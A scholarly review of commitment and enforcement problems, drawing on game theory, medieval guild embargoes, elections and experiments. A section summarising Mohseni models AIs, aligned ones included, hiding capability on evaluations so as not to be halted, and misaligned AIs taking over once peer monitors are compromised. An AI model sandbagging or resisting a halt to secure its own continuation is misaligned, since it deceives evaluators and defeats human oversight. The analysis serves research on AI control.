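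Patell and Guest's limited optimism about restraint rests mostly on rivals' uncertainty. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. If the rival gives each an even chance and treats them as independent, it sees a 12.5 per cent risk of being destroyed, which is below the 20 per cent at which it would fight in the example above. Several weak measures together might keep the risk below that level. The promise may also need to last only until others catch up. These are good reasons to think restraint could help early on. But if the rival became sure that the advantage was real and that the United States was about to have it, the risk would rise to 50 per cent. When rivals are certain on all three counts, Patell and Guest think a credible promise would take both great political effort and technical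 breakthroughs.

### When the growing party is the AI itself

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models a relationship between humanity and a far more capable AI, and asks whether humans can remain better off than they were before AI if the AI gives their welfare no weight. The AI is now the bound party, and the humans who rely on the arrangement must also enforce it with whatever leverage they have.

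Humans get a share x of one unit of resources, and their payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive the resources are when humans use them. Before AI, they had everything and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s, so a smaller share can give them the same payoff. This requires sx = 1, so the share they need is 1/s. Mohseni's figures mostly use s = 3, for which humans need a third of all resources. At s = 10, they need a tenth.

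Bargaining guarantees humans only their fallback, not that share. The fallback is what they would have if no agreement were reached, and it may be worse than life before AI. War would lower it, and so would an AI that outbid humans for land, energy and materials. If a breakdown in bargaining would cost humans half of their former payoff, the fallback is about 0.32. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power could offer only slightly more than that, unless it had to pay more to keep humans working. Humans would still do better to accept, so a peaceful, voluntary deal could leave them with half of what they once had.

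Now suppose the AI needs nothing from humans and gives their welfare no weight. If it agrees to leave them a share x, it keeps a fraction 1 − x of its maximum output. If bargaining fails it takes everything, but humans destroy a fraction γ of that output, which leaves it 1 − γ. It prefers the agreement only if x is less than γ. Humans need x to be more than 1/s. An agreement that leaves them better off than before AI is therefore possible only if

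γ > 1/s.

At s = 10, humans must be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce, and at s = 3 more than a third. If the AI still partly depends on human help, the value of that help counts towards this threshold. For example, an AI that can produce 95 per cent of its output alone loses 5 per cent without humans, so at s = 10 they would need to be able to destroy more than another 5 per cent. Meeting the threshold makes a good agreement possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a strong bargainer can still push humans towards their fallback.

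### Does leverage fall as capability rises?

Mohseni assumes that it does. The assumption carries much of his argument, and it could fail in several ways.

Greater capability does not in itself reduce the relative value of human help. An AI that becomes ten times as productive gains ten times as much from cooperation, but it also produces ten times as much alone. Human help loses relative value if the AI learns to do without humans. Robots that could run the whole supply chain for computing would bring it much closer to that point, while new tasks that only humans can do might keep it dependent. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring how much AI systems still need human labour, chips and power, as well as what they can do.

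Suppose humans can destroy 5 units of output. If the AI could produce 20, that is 25 per cent, more than the tenth they need at s = 10. If it could produce 200, the same damage is only 2.5 per cent, which is too little at s = 10. But if s has also risen tenfold, to 100, they need only 1 per cent of the resources, so 2.5 per cent is enough. Human leverage can therefore survive if AI makes human resources more productive about as fast as it makes itself more productive. It can also survive if the possible damage grows with output, as it might if all the output passed through a few vulnerable data centres. Mohseni doubts that human needs can keep shrinking, since people require land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far. That seems right in the long run, but we don't know how soon those limits would matter.

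Leverage also belongs to particular people. If several interchangeable groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only its fallback. In an example Mohseni computes, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls computing and its supply chain. The elite stays above its pre-AI baseline until the AI is 92 per cent independent, even if the AI has no goodwill toward it. Everyone else needs considerable goodwill from the AI to stay above their baseline by the time it is half independent. Their worse position follows from his assumptions that they bargain more weakly and would lose more in a conflict. Still, if governments rely on control of chips to enforce limits on AI, whoever holds the chips may be protecting only themselves.

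Once leverage is gone, the outcome depends on alignment, which the model defines as the weight α, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to human welfare. For a fully independent AI that produces κ units of output per unit of resources, the required weight is at least κx/(κx + 0.63), where x is the share humans need. At s = 10, this minimum is about 0.61 if κ is 10, 0.94 if κ is 100 and 0.99 if κ is 1,000. The exact values depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs. The rise towards 1 depends on a premise that Mohseni calls insatiable goals, under which more capable AIs find ever more valuable uses for each extra unit of resources. He solved the model for thousands of parameter combinations. Where the AI was highly independent, bargained strongly and could inflict heavy losses on humans in a conflict, the median required weight was 0.98 under this premise and 0.51 without it.

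### Stopping in time

While humans still have leverage, they can refuse to let the AI grow stronger. In Mohseni's two-period model, they can halt the transition and keep their present agreement, or continue and bargain later with a stronger AI. If they expect worse terms later, they halt, even when another division would have left both sides better off. The logic is the same as in Fearon's account of preventive war, but without the fighting.

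A somewhat better-aligned AI can make the problem worse. In one of Mohseni's examples, humans halt needlessly in 65 per cent of the possible later situations if the AI gives their welfare no weight, and in 86 per cent if the weight is 0.8. The more generous AI gives them a better deal at the start, so they have more to lose by going on. The needless halts disappear only above a weight of about 0.995.

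They would also disappear if the AI could bind itself to a later share. But the binding device would have to constrain a party that might by then be able to outthink whoever enforced it. The device's terms must also be negotiated, so they depend on the balance of power at the time. Mohseni concludes that people should build such devices while they can still stop the transition.

Making a halt depend on a capability threshold gives a capable AI a reason to fail the test. Suppose the AI values being allowed to continue at 10, and evaluators catch 30 per cent of attempts to hide ability. Hiding is worth 7 on average, so the AI will hide if the drawbacks of hiding are below 7 on the same scale. In Mohseni's model, every highly capable AI hides its ability, provided such AIs are not too common and humans would halt any they recognised. Aligned ones hide too, because they also value continuing.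 Evaluators can therefore infer little about capability from a low score, and catching an AI hiding its ability is no evidence that it has bad intentions. Mohseni advises against making a halt depend on capability alone.

### Trade, indifference and law

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2026) that both of Fearon's causes of war, information failures and commitment problems, are unusually likely between humans and AI. He and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose a remedy in *AI rights for human safety* (2026). As Mohseni summarises their case, AIs with legal rights to make contracts and hold property could trade repeatedly with humans, to the benefit of both. An AI that expected to profit from future trade would have something to lose by turning on its partners, as the repeated-game condition requires.

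Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable AIs from their proposal, since these "may simply not need anything from humans" and might run no risk in attacking them. Mohseni's model explains this limit. As the AI stops depending on humans, its gains from trade with them fall to zero, and it no longer has reason to behave well to keep a right to trade. Contract rights might still keep the peace with less capable systems, which would give humans more time. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* is a discouraging parallel. It lost its mitochondrion, the part of a cell that usually supplies its energy, after it acquired a pathway that made the mitochondrion unnecessary.

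Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues instead that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them, and that humans who want only a comfortable life would need few resources. Mohseni agrees that if the AI can get everything it wants without touching what humans have, they keep their old standard of living even if bargaining fails and the AI promises nothing. He thinks this is less likely than Barnett does, because an AI with an open-ended goal could always use more land and energy. If it gives human welfare no weight, whatever it leaves to humans is a loss to it, however rich the world becomes. He adds that people may also want to be able to correct the AI, which even an AI with modest goals might resist. The dispute depends on what future AIs will want, which no bargaining model can determine.

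A court can hold a rich company to a contract with a poor customer, but the law can bind an AI only if somebody can enforce it against the AI. Mohseni argues that once humans have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself, and people would have to trust that instead.

Mohseni also considers AIs that police one another. Suppose aligned AIs leave humans a tenth of their resources, misaligned ones leave nothing, and AIs multiply in proportion to what they keep. Honest monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take half of what each one has, an average penalty of 25 per cent. That outweighs the tenth an AI gains by leaving humans nothing, so misaligned AIs die out when they are rare. But if the monitors come from the same population, detection gets worse as misalignment spreads. Once more than 60 per cent of the AIs are misaligned, the average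 penalty falls below a tenth and the misaligned ones take over. Mohseni recommends drawing the monitors from outside the population they watch.

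## Theory: how a named line helps weaker parties act together

People who are each too weak to enforce a commitment may be able to enforce it together. A ruler needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and will fall if enough of them resist at once. But anyone who resists alone suffers for it and changes nothing, so each may wait for the others to begin.

### When bystanders join in

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) modelled the defence of citizens' rights as a problem of this kind. Each year a ruler chooses whether to wrong one of two groups, both or neither. Both groups see what he has done, and each decides whether to resist without knowing what the other will do. A group loses something by resisting, and resistance undoes the wrong only if both groups resist.

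Suppose a ruler can seize 3 from either of two groups, the northerners and the southerners, and resisting costs a group 1 whether or not it succeeds. He robs only the northerners. If both groups resist, the northerners spend 1 and get 3 back. If the northerners resist alone, they lose another 1, so they should resist only if they see a better than one in three chance that the southerners will join them. But the southerners have lost nothing, and joining would cost them 1. If they thought only about this year, they would stay at home. The northerners would expect that and not resist, so the ruler could rob them safely.

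The southerners have a reason to join if they expect the northerners to defend them later. Suppose that without such help the ruler would rob them once every ten years on average, an expected loss of 0.3 a year. If they value next year's benefits at 80 per cent of this year's, safety from next year onwards is worth four times 0.3, or 1.2, which is more than the 1 they must give up now, so they join. At 75 per cent, safety is worth only 0.9 and they stay out.

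This works only if the northerners' future help depends on what the southerners do today. A draft of *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2006) calls the understanding between the groups a social consensus, although they may disagree about everything except when to resist. Each group expects that if it fails to help the other, the understanding will end and the ruler will be free to wrong them both. If they recognise the same line, both groups can tell when the understanding is at stake. Without one, the southerners might take the seizure for an ordinary tax, and the northerners might not hold their absence against them. If both groups know the rule that the ruler may not take property without a trial, a seizure without a trial tests whether they will help each other. The southerners then stand to lose 1.2 by staying at home, although the line has not made anyone stronger or reduced the losses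 from resisting.

With the same payoffs, however, the groups could just as well remain passive for ever, because neither gains by resisting if it expects the other to do nothing. To resist together, each group must therefore both recognise the line and expect the other to act on it.

The ruler can try to buy off the bystander. If he gives the southerners 0.5 of what he took, they give up 1.5 in all by resisting, which is more than the 1.2 at which they value their future safety. Fearon answers that they should distrust such gifts, since nobody will help them when the ruler takes the gift back. That is good advice if the 1.2 doesn't already account for this risk, but a rich enough ruler can always raise his offer.

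In Fearon's version with many citizens, people who get little from the existing order will not make sacrifices to restore it. The ruler also needs to satisfy only as many people as it takes to depose him. If a few army officers and landowners can depose him, a line may protect them very well while everyone else gets nothing.

Some of the people who must act together may work for the ruler. Dragu and Polborn (2021) argue that human rights laws can coordinate the officials who would carry out abuses. An official who thinks his colleagues will obey an illegal order has little reason to refuse it alone. If all the officials know what the law forbids, and know that the others know it too, he may expect his colleagues to refuse as well. Publicising the law could therefore restrain a government even if officials learned nothing new from it about right and wrong.

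### Why one merchant's boycott failed

Foreign merchants in medieval Europe faced a similar difficulty. Rulers of trading cities wanted their business, but could rob them or leave them to a mob once they arrived. In Boston, England, in about 1241, a Flemish merchant accused an English trader of not repaying a loan, and English merchants beat and robbed the Flemings. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) argued that merchant guilds developed because they made rulers' promises of safety believable.

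A merchant cheated by a ruler could refuse to come back, and the ruler would lose the taxes that merchant paid. Greif explains in a later chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, why this did not work once trade had grown. When a city already has as many merchants as it can usefully hold, others take over nearly all the business of one who leaves, so the ruler loses little tax.

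Suppose 1,000 merchants visit a city each year. The city spends 50 marks protecting each merchant and keeps another 50 from each one's taxes after that expense. Its loss from a boycott grows with the square of the number who stay away: one absent merchant costs it 0.05 marks a year, ten cost it 5, and all 1,000 cost it 50,000. If the city values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's, these losses come to 0.45, 45 and 450,000 marks over all future years. The city saves 50 marks by leaving one merchant unprotected, so it can ignore a boycott by him alone or with nine friends, but not an embargo by all 1,000. Even if the merchants had only one chance in a thousand of discovering the abuse and calling an embargo, the city's expected loss would be 450 marks.

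An embargo is hard to maintain because each merchant who breaks it becomes more valuable to the city. The city can offer him good terms, and he can trust them because it would now lose more if he left. By the formula in Greif's chapter, the city in this example would have reason to deal honestly with up to 941 of the 1,000 merchants even during an embargo. If that many came back, the embargo would cost the city about 174 marks a year instead of 50,000. The city could then profit by cheating a few dozen merchants at once.

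Besides announcing that a ruler had crossed the line, a guild therefore had to find out about abuses and be able to punish members who went on trading. Many guilds could withdraw valuable privileges in their home towns. Under a Flemish regulation of 1240, a merchant who defied a ban could not sell, lodge or eat with the others. Genoa watched its traders closely during its embargo of the Persian city of Tabriz in the 1340s. When the merchant Tommaso Gentile fell ill on the way to China and went home through Tabriz, his father had to justify the journey to Genoa's board of overseas trade. The board acquitted Tommaso because he had been forced to take that route and had carried no merchandise.

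Bruges learned which foreign merchants could act together. In 1280, after repeated abuses, most of them moved their trade to Aardenburg, and two years later Bruges agreed to treat them better. It kept its word to the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but not to the Germans, whose local association had authority only over traders in Bruges. The German towns then learned to discipline one another. When merchants from Bremen refused to join an embargo of Norway in 1284, the other towns shut them out of every German trading post abroad. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans embargoed Bruges by themselves and won. In 1358 Bruges tried to defeat another embargo by offering privileges to Cologne. Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms with the Germans in 1360.

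These episodes fit the theory well, though German trade may also have become more valuable to Bruges in the meantime. Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute one part of it. In their version of the model, guilds had to be able to restrict membership but did not need to punish members who broke an embargo. The German towns evidently thought punishment was necessary, since they stationed ships in the Danish straits to stop their own merchants from smuggling food to Norway.

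Rulers often helped foreign merchants to organise by letting them hold courts and elect consuls. According to Greif, this benefited the rulers, much as a company benefits from the right to be sued. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, makes a similar argument about a leader who needs supporters. They will doubt his promises of reward, so he can do better by organising them so that they could bring him down.

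The German towns could punish their own merchants without help from Bruges, but groups within a state may need the state's help to punish their members. *Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk 2019) describes elites who must deter the state from abusing its power while relying on it to discipline defectors among them. The ruler can then weaken the group by declining to punish the defectors.

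### Why "none" holds better than "a little"

People without a guild to direct them may still coordinate through a focal point. Schelling's best-known example is two people who must meet in New York but have not agreed on a place. Many of the people he asked chose Grand Central Station at noon. The choice works if each person expects the other to think of it, even if another place would be better for meeting.

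Limits raise the same difficulty. Suppose three villages store their grain together, and any two of them could stop the steward from stealing it. They have agreed that he may take "a little" for himself. One village thinks this means 5 sacks, another 10 and the third 15, so he can take 10 sacks and anger only one village. If they had agreed that he takes none, all three would have seen the first missing sack as a breach. He would also have been easier to catch, because anyone who saw him carry off a single sack would know he had broken the agreement, whereas enforcing a limit of 10 requires somebody to keep count.

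A limit of "none" has weaknesses too. If the villages overlook the first sack because it hardly matters, they have no obvious place to stop after that. The limit also rules out small exceptions that might have done some good. And for some things, such as taxes, such a limit is not practical.

A number can work nearly as well if everyone already knows it. In about 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged a group of Jewish traders, the Maghribis, a tariff of 10 per cent, although Islamic law specified 5. As Greif recounts, they sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year the ruler withdrew the extra tariff. The traders did not have to agree on a fair tariff, because the law already set one. Their success also depended on having somewhere else to send their goods.

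### Elections as a public signal

Both groups in Weingast's game see exactly what the ruler has done, but in a large country most people see only what has happened to themselves. A farmer whose taxes have doubled may not know whether his neighbours' have too. Fearon (2011) argues in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* that an electoral calendar can help citizens act together despite this.

In Fearon's draft, citizens who protest go unnoticed unless enough others join them. A ruler can therefore rob citizens one at a time without risk, so if the country is at peace, she must be keeping everything. Elections let citizens rebel together without having to see the theft itself. If the ruler cancels an election, they all find out at once and can act together. If she holds it, the votes combine what each of them knows privately about her rule, and they can rebel together if she loses and refuses to leave.

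Elections also spare citizens some mistaken rebellions. Fearon models a single citizen who sees how well off he is but not what the ruler did. Suppose the ruler has 10 to distribute each year, the citizen loses 2 if he rebels, and both value next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's. One year in five, bad luck stops whatever she gives him from arriving. If he could see her decisions, he could hold her to a bargain that gave him 7.2 a year on average. If his only recourse is to rebel whenever times are bad, he gets 5.36 at best, and even an honest ruler loses office one year in five. If he can instead ask her to leave, and she knows that he will rebel if she refuses, he gets 5.76 because he no longer has to fight, though she still loses office as often.

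The ruler in this scheme has to supply the evidence against herself, and failing to supply it counts as a violation. The same arrangement might help with a capability threshold. If a developer had promised to publish test results by a certain date, outsiders could at least see whether it had missed the deadline. The test could still be badly designed, just as an election can be rigged.

### Salami tactics

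Fearon regards subtle fraud as the weak point of elections. An elected ruler who wants to stay in power may ban one opponent, buy a television station, fill the electoral commission with supporters and add some votes in a few districts. Citizens who would rebel if she cancelled an election may not agree that any of these steps justifies rebellion.

Salami tactics discourage the weaker side from enforcing a commitment. Suppose it loses 1 from each slice and would lose 5 by enforcing. No single slice is worth punishing for its own sake, though ten add up to a loss of 10, so enforcing at the start would be worthwhile if it prevented all ten. But the bound party might stop after the first slice anyway, so the enforcer is tempted to wait, and it can reason the same way after the second. Once six slices are gone, enforcing can save at most 4, which is less than the 5 it would lose.

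A line stops this if everyone treats the slice that crosses it as a decision about all the later ones. Suppose the line permits three slices and forbids the fourth. Enforcers who expect to lose all the remaining slices if they overlook the fourth stand to lose 7, so they will accept a loss of 5 to prevent it, and the bound party does better to stop at three. If the line instead permits seven slices and forbids the eighth, enforcers have only 3 left to protect. They will not accept a loss of 5 to protect 3, so the bound party can take all ten. The line therefore has to come early enough that the slices beyond it are worth defending.

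Enforcement must also stop the later slices. If a response undoes one slice and the bound party begins again a month later, the enforcers have lost 5 to save 1. This is a serious problem when the bound party is much stronger, because it may be able to keep trying for longer than the enforcers can keep responding. Schelling's alternative, a modest punishment for each step, would suit the enforcers better if they lost little enough by imposing it. If they lost 0.5 per slice, they could respond to each one as it came and would not need a line.

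Drawing the line at the fourth slice also concedes the first three. A cautious party that would have taken only one, unsure how much others would tolerate, now knows it can take three. A line is most likely to lead to this when the permitted conduct does real harm and uncertainty had been holding the bound party back. The political scientist Dan Altman has studied how states worked around red lines in past crises.

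### Precise rules and vague standards

Enforcers could try to preserve that uncertainty by using a vague standard instead of a precise rule. Suppose a rule allows the bound party to take 10, and if it takes more, it loses everything it took and another 20. The party then takes 10. If the rule instead allows "a reasonable amount", which the enforcers are equally likely to read as 6, 10 or 14, the party can safely take 6. If it takes 10, it has a two in three chance of keeping the 10 and a one in three chance of losing 20, so on average it gains nothing. It therefore takes only 6.

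If the party is so strong that the enforcers can make it lose only 1 on top of what it took, vagueness no longer has this effect. The party can expect about 6.3 from taking 10, which is better than a certain 6, so it takes as much as it would under the precise rule and clashes with the enforcers one time in three. Vagueness can restrain a party with a lot to lose, but those who most need protection often face a party that the enforcers can't punish much.

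The example also assumes that the enforcers act together once the party has gone beyond their reading of the rule, but under a vague standard they may not. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) consider a community with no central authority, whose members can punish an offender only by refusing to deal with him or by damaging his reputation. They argue that to enforce law, the members need a shared scheme of what is punishable and an institution that can say what the scheme contains. For the arrangement to last, its rules must be stable, open, general and clear.

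But a precise rule also shows the bound party what it may do instead. In an example from *Missing Discussions* (2024), divine law sets a 10 per cent tax on certain goods but leaves open how the ruler can spend the money. He can collect exactly 10 per cent and spend it on himself without crossing any line his subjects have agreed on. They could fill the gap by dividing authority so that he needs someone else's consent to spend the money, but this would add administrative costs and slow decisions.

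Drafters can also fill gaps by adding detail. After the embargo of 1358, the German towns had their privileges in Bruges written out "in much detail as to prevent any one-sided interpretations." The two sides had been quarrelling for decades, so they had a fair idea of which situations the charter needed to cover. People who draft a rule for something new lack that experience. Calvert and Johnson (1998), in *Interpretation and Coordination in Constitutional Politics*, describe life under a constitution as an unending series of coordination problems, in which settling one never gives perfect guidance for the next. People have to argue about which past case the new one resembles. The text does not settle these arguments, because what people will regard as an "act of secession" depends on who they are and what has just happened.

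### When the bound party interprets the line

A bound party that takes part in these arguments does not need to win them. In the earlier example, the northerners and southerners share a rule against seizures without trial. The ruler takes northern property and announces that it was a fine, which the rule allows. Neither group believes him. But the southerners would give up 1 for future safety worth 1.2, and they get nothing for it if the northerners do not resist as well. They will join only if they are more than 83 per cent sure that the northerners will resist. If they think there is a one in five chance that the northerners will accept the ruler's explanation, they will not join. The northerners, who needed only a one in three chance of support, can foresee this and give up too.

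A ruler's reinterpretation can succeed even if it persuades nobody, as long as each enforcer fears that it might persuade others. Bystanders are the easiest to draw away from the others because they have the least to gain. The ruler can choose a reading that favours them, for instance by announcing that fines apply only in the north. Bruges tried something similar in 1358 when it offered privileges to Cologne, but a ruler who changes an interpretation can claim that he is offering nobody anything.

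A sovereign who can rewrite a rule does not need a clever reading to get around it. PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* features an article by Douglass North and Weingast on seventeenth-century England, which argues that the same rule has quite different effects depending on whether the sovereign can readily revise it. A developer that writes and interprets its own capability threshold is in much the same position. Its staff, customers and regulators may each doubt a decision without knowing whether the others do too.

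An outside judge can help enforcers act together by giving them one shared reading of events. In the Armenian presidential election of 2003, observers visited a nearly random selection of polling stations. Fearon cites a study by Susan Hyde which found that the incumbent's share of the vote was on average almost 6 per cent lower at those stations. Some rulers may welcome observers. Little (2012), in *Elections, Fraud, and Election Monitoring in the Shadow of Revolution*, models citizens who expect fraud and discount the official result accordingly, so an incumbent gains nothing on average by cheating. Observers reduce fraud by limiting his ability to cheat, and he may then be willing to hold an election that he would otherwise have avoided.

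The judge is useful only if people listen to the same one. Fearon reports that Thomas Carothers, who studies efforts to promote democracy, was concerned that observer groups often sent confused signals as they multiplied. A ruler who can choose among several verdicts will quote the most favourable, and citizens who have read a harsher one cannot be sure which their neighbours have seen.

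## Experiments on resistance, thresholds and broken promises

In Weingast's game, the ruler is safe as long as bystanders don't resist. Experimenters can measure how often bystanders resist by assigning three people the roles of the ruler and his subjects and paying them according to the outcome. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, analysed the choices of 522 students at an American and an Australian university who played such a game for about 50 rounds.

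In each round a leader could rob one of the other two players, both or neither. A victim lost 6 units, but the leader gained only 3 because half of what he took was destroyed. If he robbed one player, he passed 1 of his 3 units to the other, the bystander. The victim and the bystander both saw what he had done, and each decided, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pay to resist. The theft failed only if both resisted. The students read neutral instructions that labelled the choices with letters and didn't mention leaders or theft.

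In a single round, a bystander who cares only about money will not resist, because she would have to pay to do so and would lose her share. Two victims have a better reason to resist together, and leaders soon learned to rob mostly one player at a time. Nearly half of all attempts to rob both players came in the first ten rounds, when the players defeated 69 per cent of them. After that, 95.5 per cent of thefts had a single victim.

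When the experimenters formed new groups at random every round, leaders robbed one player in 92.5 per cent of the later rounds. Everyone could see what the leader had done, so uncertainty about the facts cannot explain why so few people resisted. But the instructions did not label theft as forbidden, so the experiment does not show how much a named threshold would have increased resistance.

### When the leader can retaliate

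Weingast expected repeated dealings to help, because a victim who gets help today can help in return tomorrow. In groups that stayed together for 50 rounds, the rate of theft fell to 67.4 per cent. In groups that lasted eight rounds, it was 79.8 per cent, and the difference from the baseline was only marginally significant. In groups that lasted until an eight-sided die came up 8, which took eight rounds on average, it was 87.9 per cent, not significantly different from the rate among strangers.

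Cason and Mui attribute the weak effect to retaliation, which Weingast's model left out. A leader who meets the same people again can punish bystanders for helping his victims. If the southerners help the northerners against him, he can rob the southerners next year and offer the northerners a share. The southerners will then need help from people who may prefer to take the money.

Leaders in the experiment did retaliate in this way. In some of the eight-round games, the leader kept stealing for at least six rounds. Only the bystander resisted the first theft in nine of these games, and the leader then made her the victim in eight of them. Both players resisted the first theft in another 13, and he turned on the bystander in 10 of those. These counts exclude games in which resistance made the leader give up. In 30 games the leader tried to steal but had stopped by the end, and the bystander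 had resisted in 26 of them. Helping a victim was therefore dangerous, but it usually helped a group end theft.

In another version, the experimenters shuffled the two players' labels every round, so the leader could not tell which of them had resisted before. Bystanders resisted 30.2 per cent of thefts, up from 12.8 per cent, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent. Cason and Mui conclude that the leader's threat to retaliate had been holding bystanders back. Shuffling may also have given bystanders more reason to want the thefts to stop, because a leader who always robbed the player with a certain label would now rob each of the two about half the time. Either way, enforcers are in a weaker position if the bound party can identify whoever acts first and make an example of them.

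### What a private message can do

The experimenters let some pairs exchange a single private message before deciding. Each player could tell the other whether she intended to resist, but she did not have to follow through. The leader knew about the messages but could not read them.

Among strangers, the messages reduced the rate of theft from 92.5 to 75.3 per cent, which was not significantly different from the rate in groups that spent 50 rounds together without messages. In groups that had both the messages and the 50 rounds, the rate fell below 45 per cent.

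The bystander's message mattered most. The two players jointly resisted no more than 4 per cent of thefts unless she said that she would resist. When both said they would, they jointly resisted 48 to 70 per cent of thefts, depending on how long the groups lasted. The messages also prevented some useless sacrifices, because a victim could save her money when the bystander said she would stay out. One player resisted alone in 28 to 42 per cent of thefts without messages, and in 22 to 29 per cent with them.

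These results fit the view that enforcers fail largely because they don't know what the other enforcers will do. They also suggest why a strong party might want to monitor the enforcers' messages. In an earlier version of the game, leaders who could read the messages used them to choose their victims. Cason and Mui point to a Chinese rule that made microblog users register under their real names, which critics feared would deter people from posting.

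Later experiments support the finding about communication. Cason and Mui report that Rigdon and Smith (2010) repeated the one-round game and again found less theft when players could send messages. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015), a group of people made each player's decisions. The groups resisted and stole at the same rates as individuals, and communication again helped to deter the leader. *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found that the rate of successful joint resistance rose from 15 per cent with more restricted messages to 58 per cent with free conversation. Most of this evidence comes from the same two researchers and from variants of one game, so it would be more convincing if others had tried different games.

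### A longer future with a stronger rival

Cason and Mui's leader is as strong in the last round as in the first, but Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested Fearon's prediction about a party that grows stronger. He paired students to divide a resource worth 1 in every round. One student, the rising party, proposed a division, which the other could accept or reject. After a rejection, both paid 0.2 and a computer picked a winner at random, who received the whole resource for the rest of the game. The rising party had a 30 per cent chance of winning in the first round and a 70 per cent chance in every later one.

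After each round, a computer decided at random whether the pair would continue, with a 0.7 chance of another round in one treatment and 0.3 in the other. The higher chance should discourage cooperation in this game, although political scientists usually expect a long "shadow of the future", their term for the prospect of further dealings, to encourage it.

When the chance of another round is 0.7, a game lasts 3.33 rounds on average. If the declining party rejects the first offer, it wins seven times in ten, so its expected payoff is 0.7 × 3.33 − 0.2, or about 2.13. If it accepts, it gets at most 1 in the first round. After that, the rising party has to offer only 0.24 a round to avoid a rejection, which adds about 0.56 on average. Accepting is therefore worth no more than 1.56, and the declining party should reject any first offer. When the chance of another round is 0.3, a game lasts 1.43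 rounds on average. Rejecting is worth 0.8, and because later rounds may never happen, a first offer of 0.73 is enough to avoid a rejection.

In theory, then, the declining party should reject every first offer in the long treatment and none in the short one. The 36 students in each treatment behaved very differently. Each played everyone else in their session once, then played them all again. The first time through, they rejected 54 per cent of first offers in the long treatment and 55 per cent in the short one. The second time, they rejected 63 and 51 per cent, which is weak evidence of a difference between the treatments (p = 0.08 in a one-sided test).

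Part of the problem was that students in the short treatment made low offers. The second time through, these averaged 0.63, well below 0.73, so the other side often had good reason to reject them. Tingley therefore also analysed offers of 0.7 or more separately. The second time through, students rejected 61 per cent of these in the long treatment and 35 per cent in the short one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Offers in the long treatment were also higher on average, which should have made rejection less common.

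The gap widened as students gained experience, which suggests that they were learning the logic of the game. Tingley checked this with a separate game theory class, in which some students played the long version before a lecture on repeated games and others played it afterwards. Students who had heard the lecture were about 9 per cent more likely to reject a first offer, but the confidence interval ran from 5 per cent less likely to 25 per cent more likely, so the difference may have been due to chance.

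An independent experiment by McBride and Skaperdas (2009), which Tingley cites, used a different model and also found that a longer future could make people less cooperative. Both results are consistent with the claim that patience helps a party keep its word, because that claim assumes a stable balance of power. If the balance is shifting, a patient weaker party has more reason to fight, because it cares more about the years in which it will be weak. Telling it that the relationship will be long may alarm it.

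Both treatments in Tingley's experiment had the same shift in power, so he could not separate its effect from that of a longer game. Some students may have found the gamble more attractive just because the winner would collect for longer. The students also could not make promises to each other, so the experiment shows what people may do when the stronger side cannot commit itself, but not whether a promise, a deposit or a forfeit would have reassured the weaker side. Tingley suggests testing whether talk alone would help.

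### Promises around a known or unknown threshold

In both of those games, a person had to decide whether to respond. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) made the response automatic in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, so the players only had to meet a threshold. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. In the simplest version, every member of a group lost €15 unless the group paid at least 150 poker chips into a common pool.

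Each student could contribute ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip in the pool also paid €0.05 to each member. An equal share of the target was 15 chips, which cost €6. A student who expected the others to contribute 15 each had a financial reason to do the same. If she held back her five expensive chips, she would save €4.75 after subtracting the lost payments, but the group would miss the target and she would lose €15.

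In another version, a spinning wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 chips only after the students had contributed. An extra chip within that range reduced the risk of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction was worth €0.15 to the student who paid for the chip, and she received another €0.05 directly, so an expensive chip returned €0.20 of the €1 it cost her. The same chip was worth €2 to the whole group. The group would have done best to contribute 200 chips, but each member was better off leaving the expensive ones to others.

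Before contributing, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of her own. The pledges were not binding. The table gives the average total for a group of ten.

| What the group knew | Chips pledged | Chips contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 147 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 144 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
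| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss €15 | 158 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 155 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Groups that did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than groups that did, but contributed about half as much. When students knew the threshold, 98 per cent of them contributed at least what they had pledged. When they did not, 82 per cent contributed less than they had pledged if the size of the loss was certain, and 75 per cent did so if it was uncertain. Nobody enforced the pledges in either case, and students generally kept them only when breaking them would have brought disaster on themselves.

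Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. This suggests that people who want to hold a group to a limit should work harder to establish where the danger begins than to estimate how bad it will be. But even a known threshold left little room for error. In each of the two groups that failed, a single student contributed far less than she had pledged.

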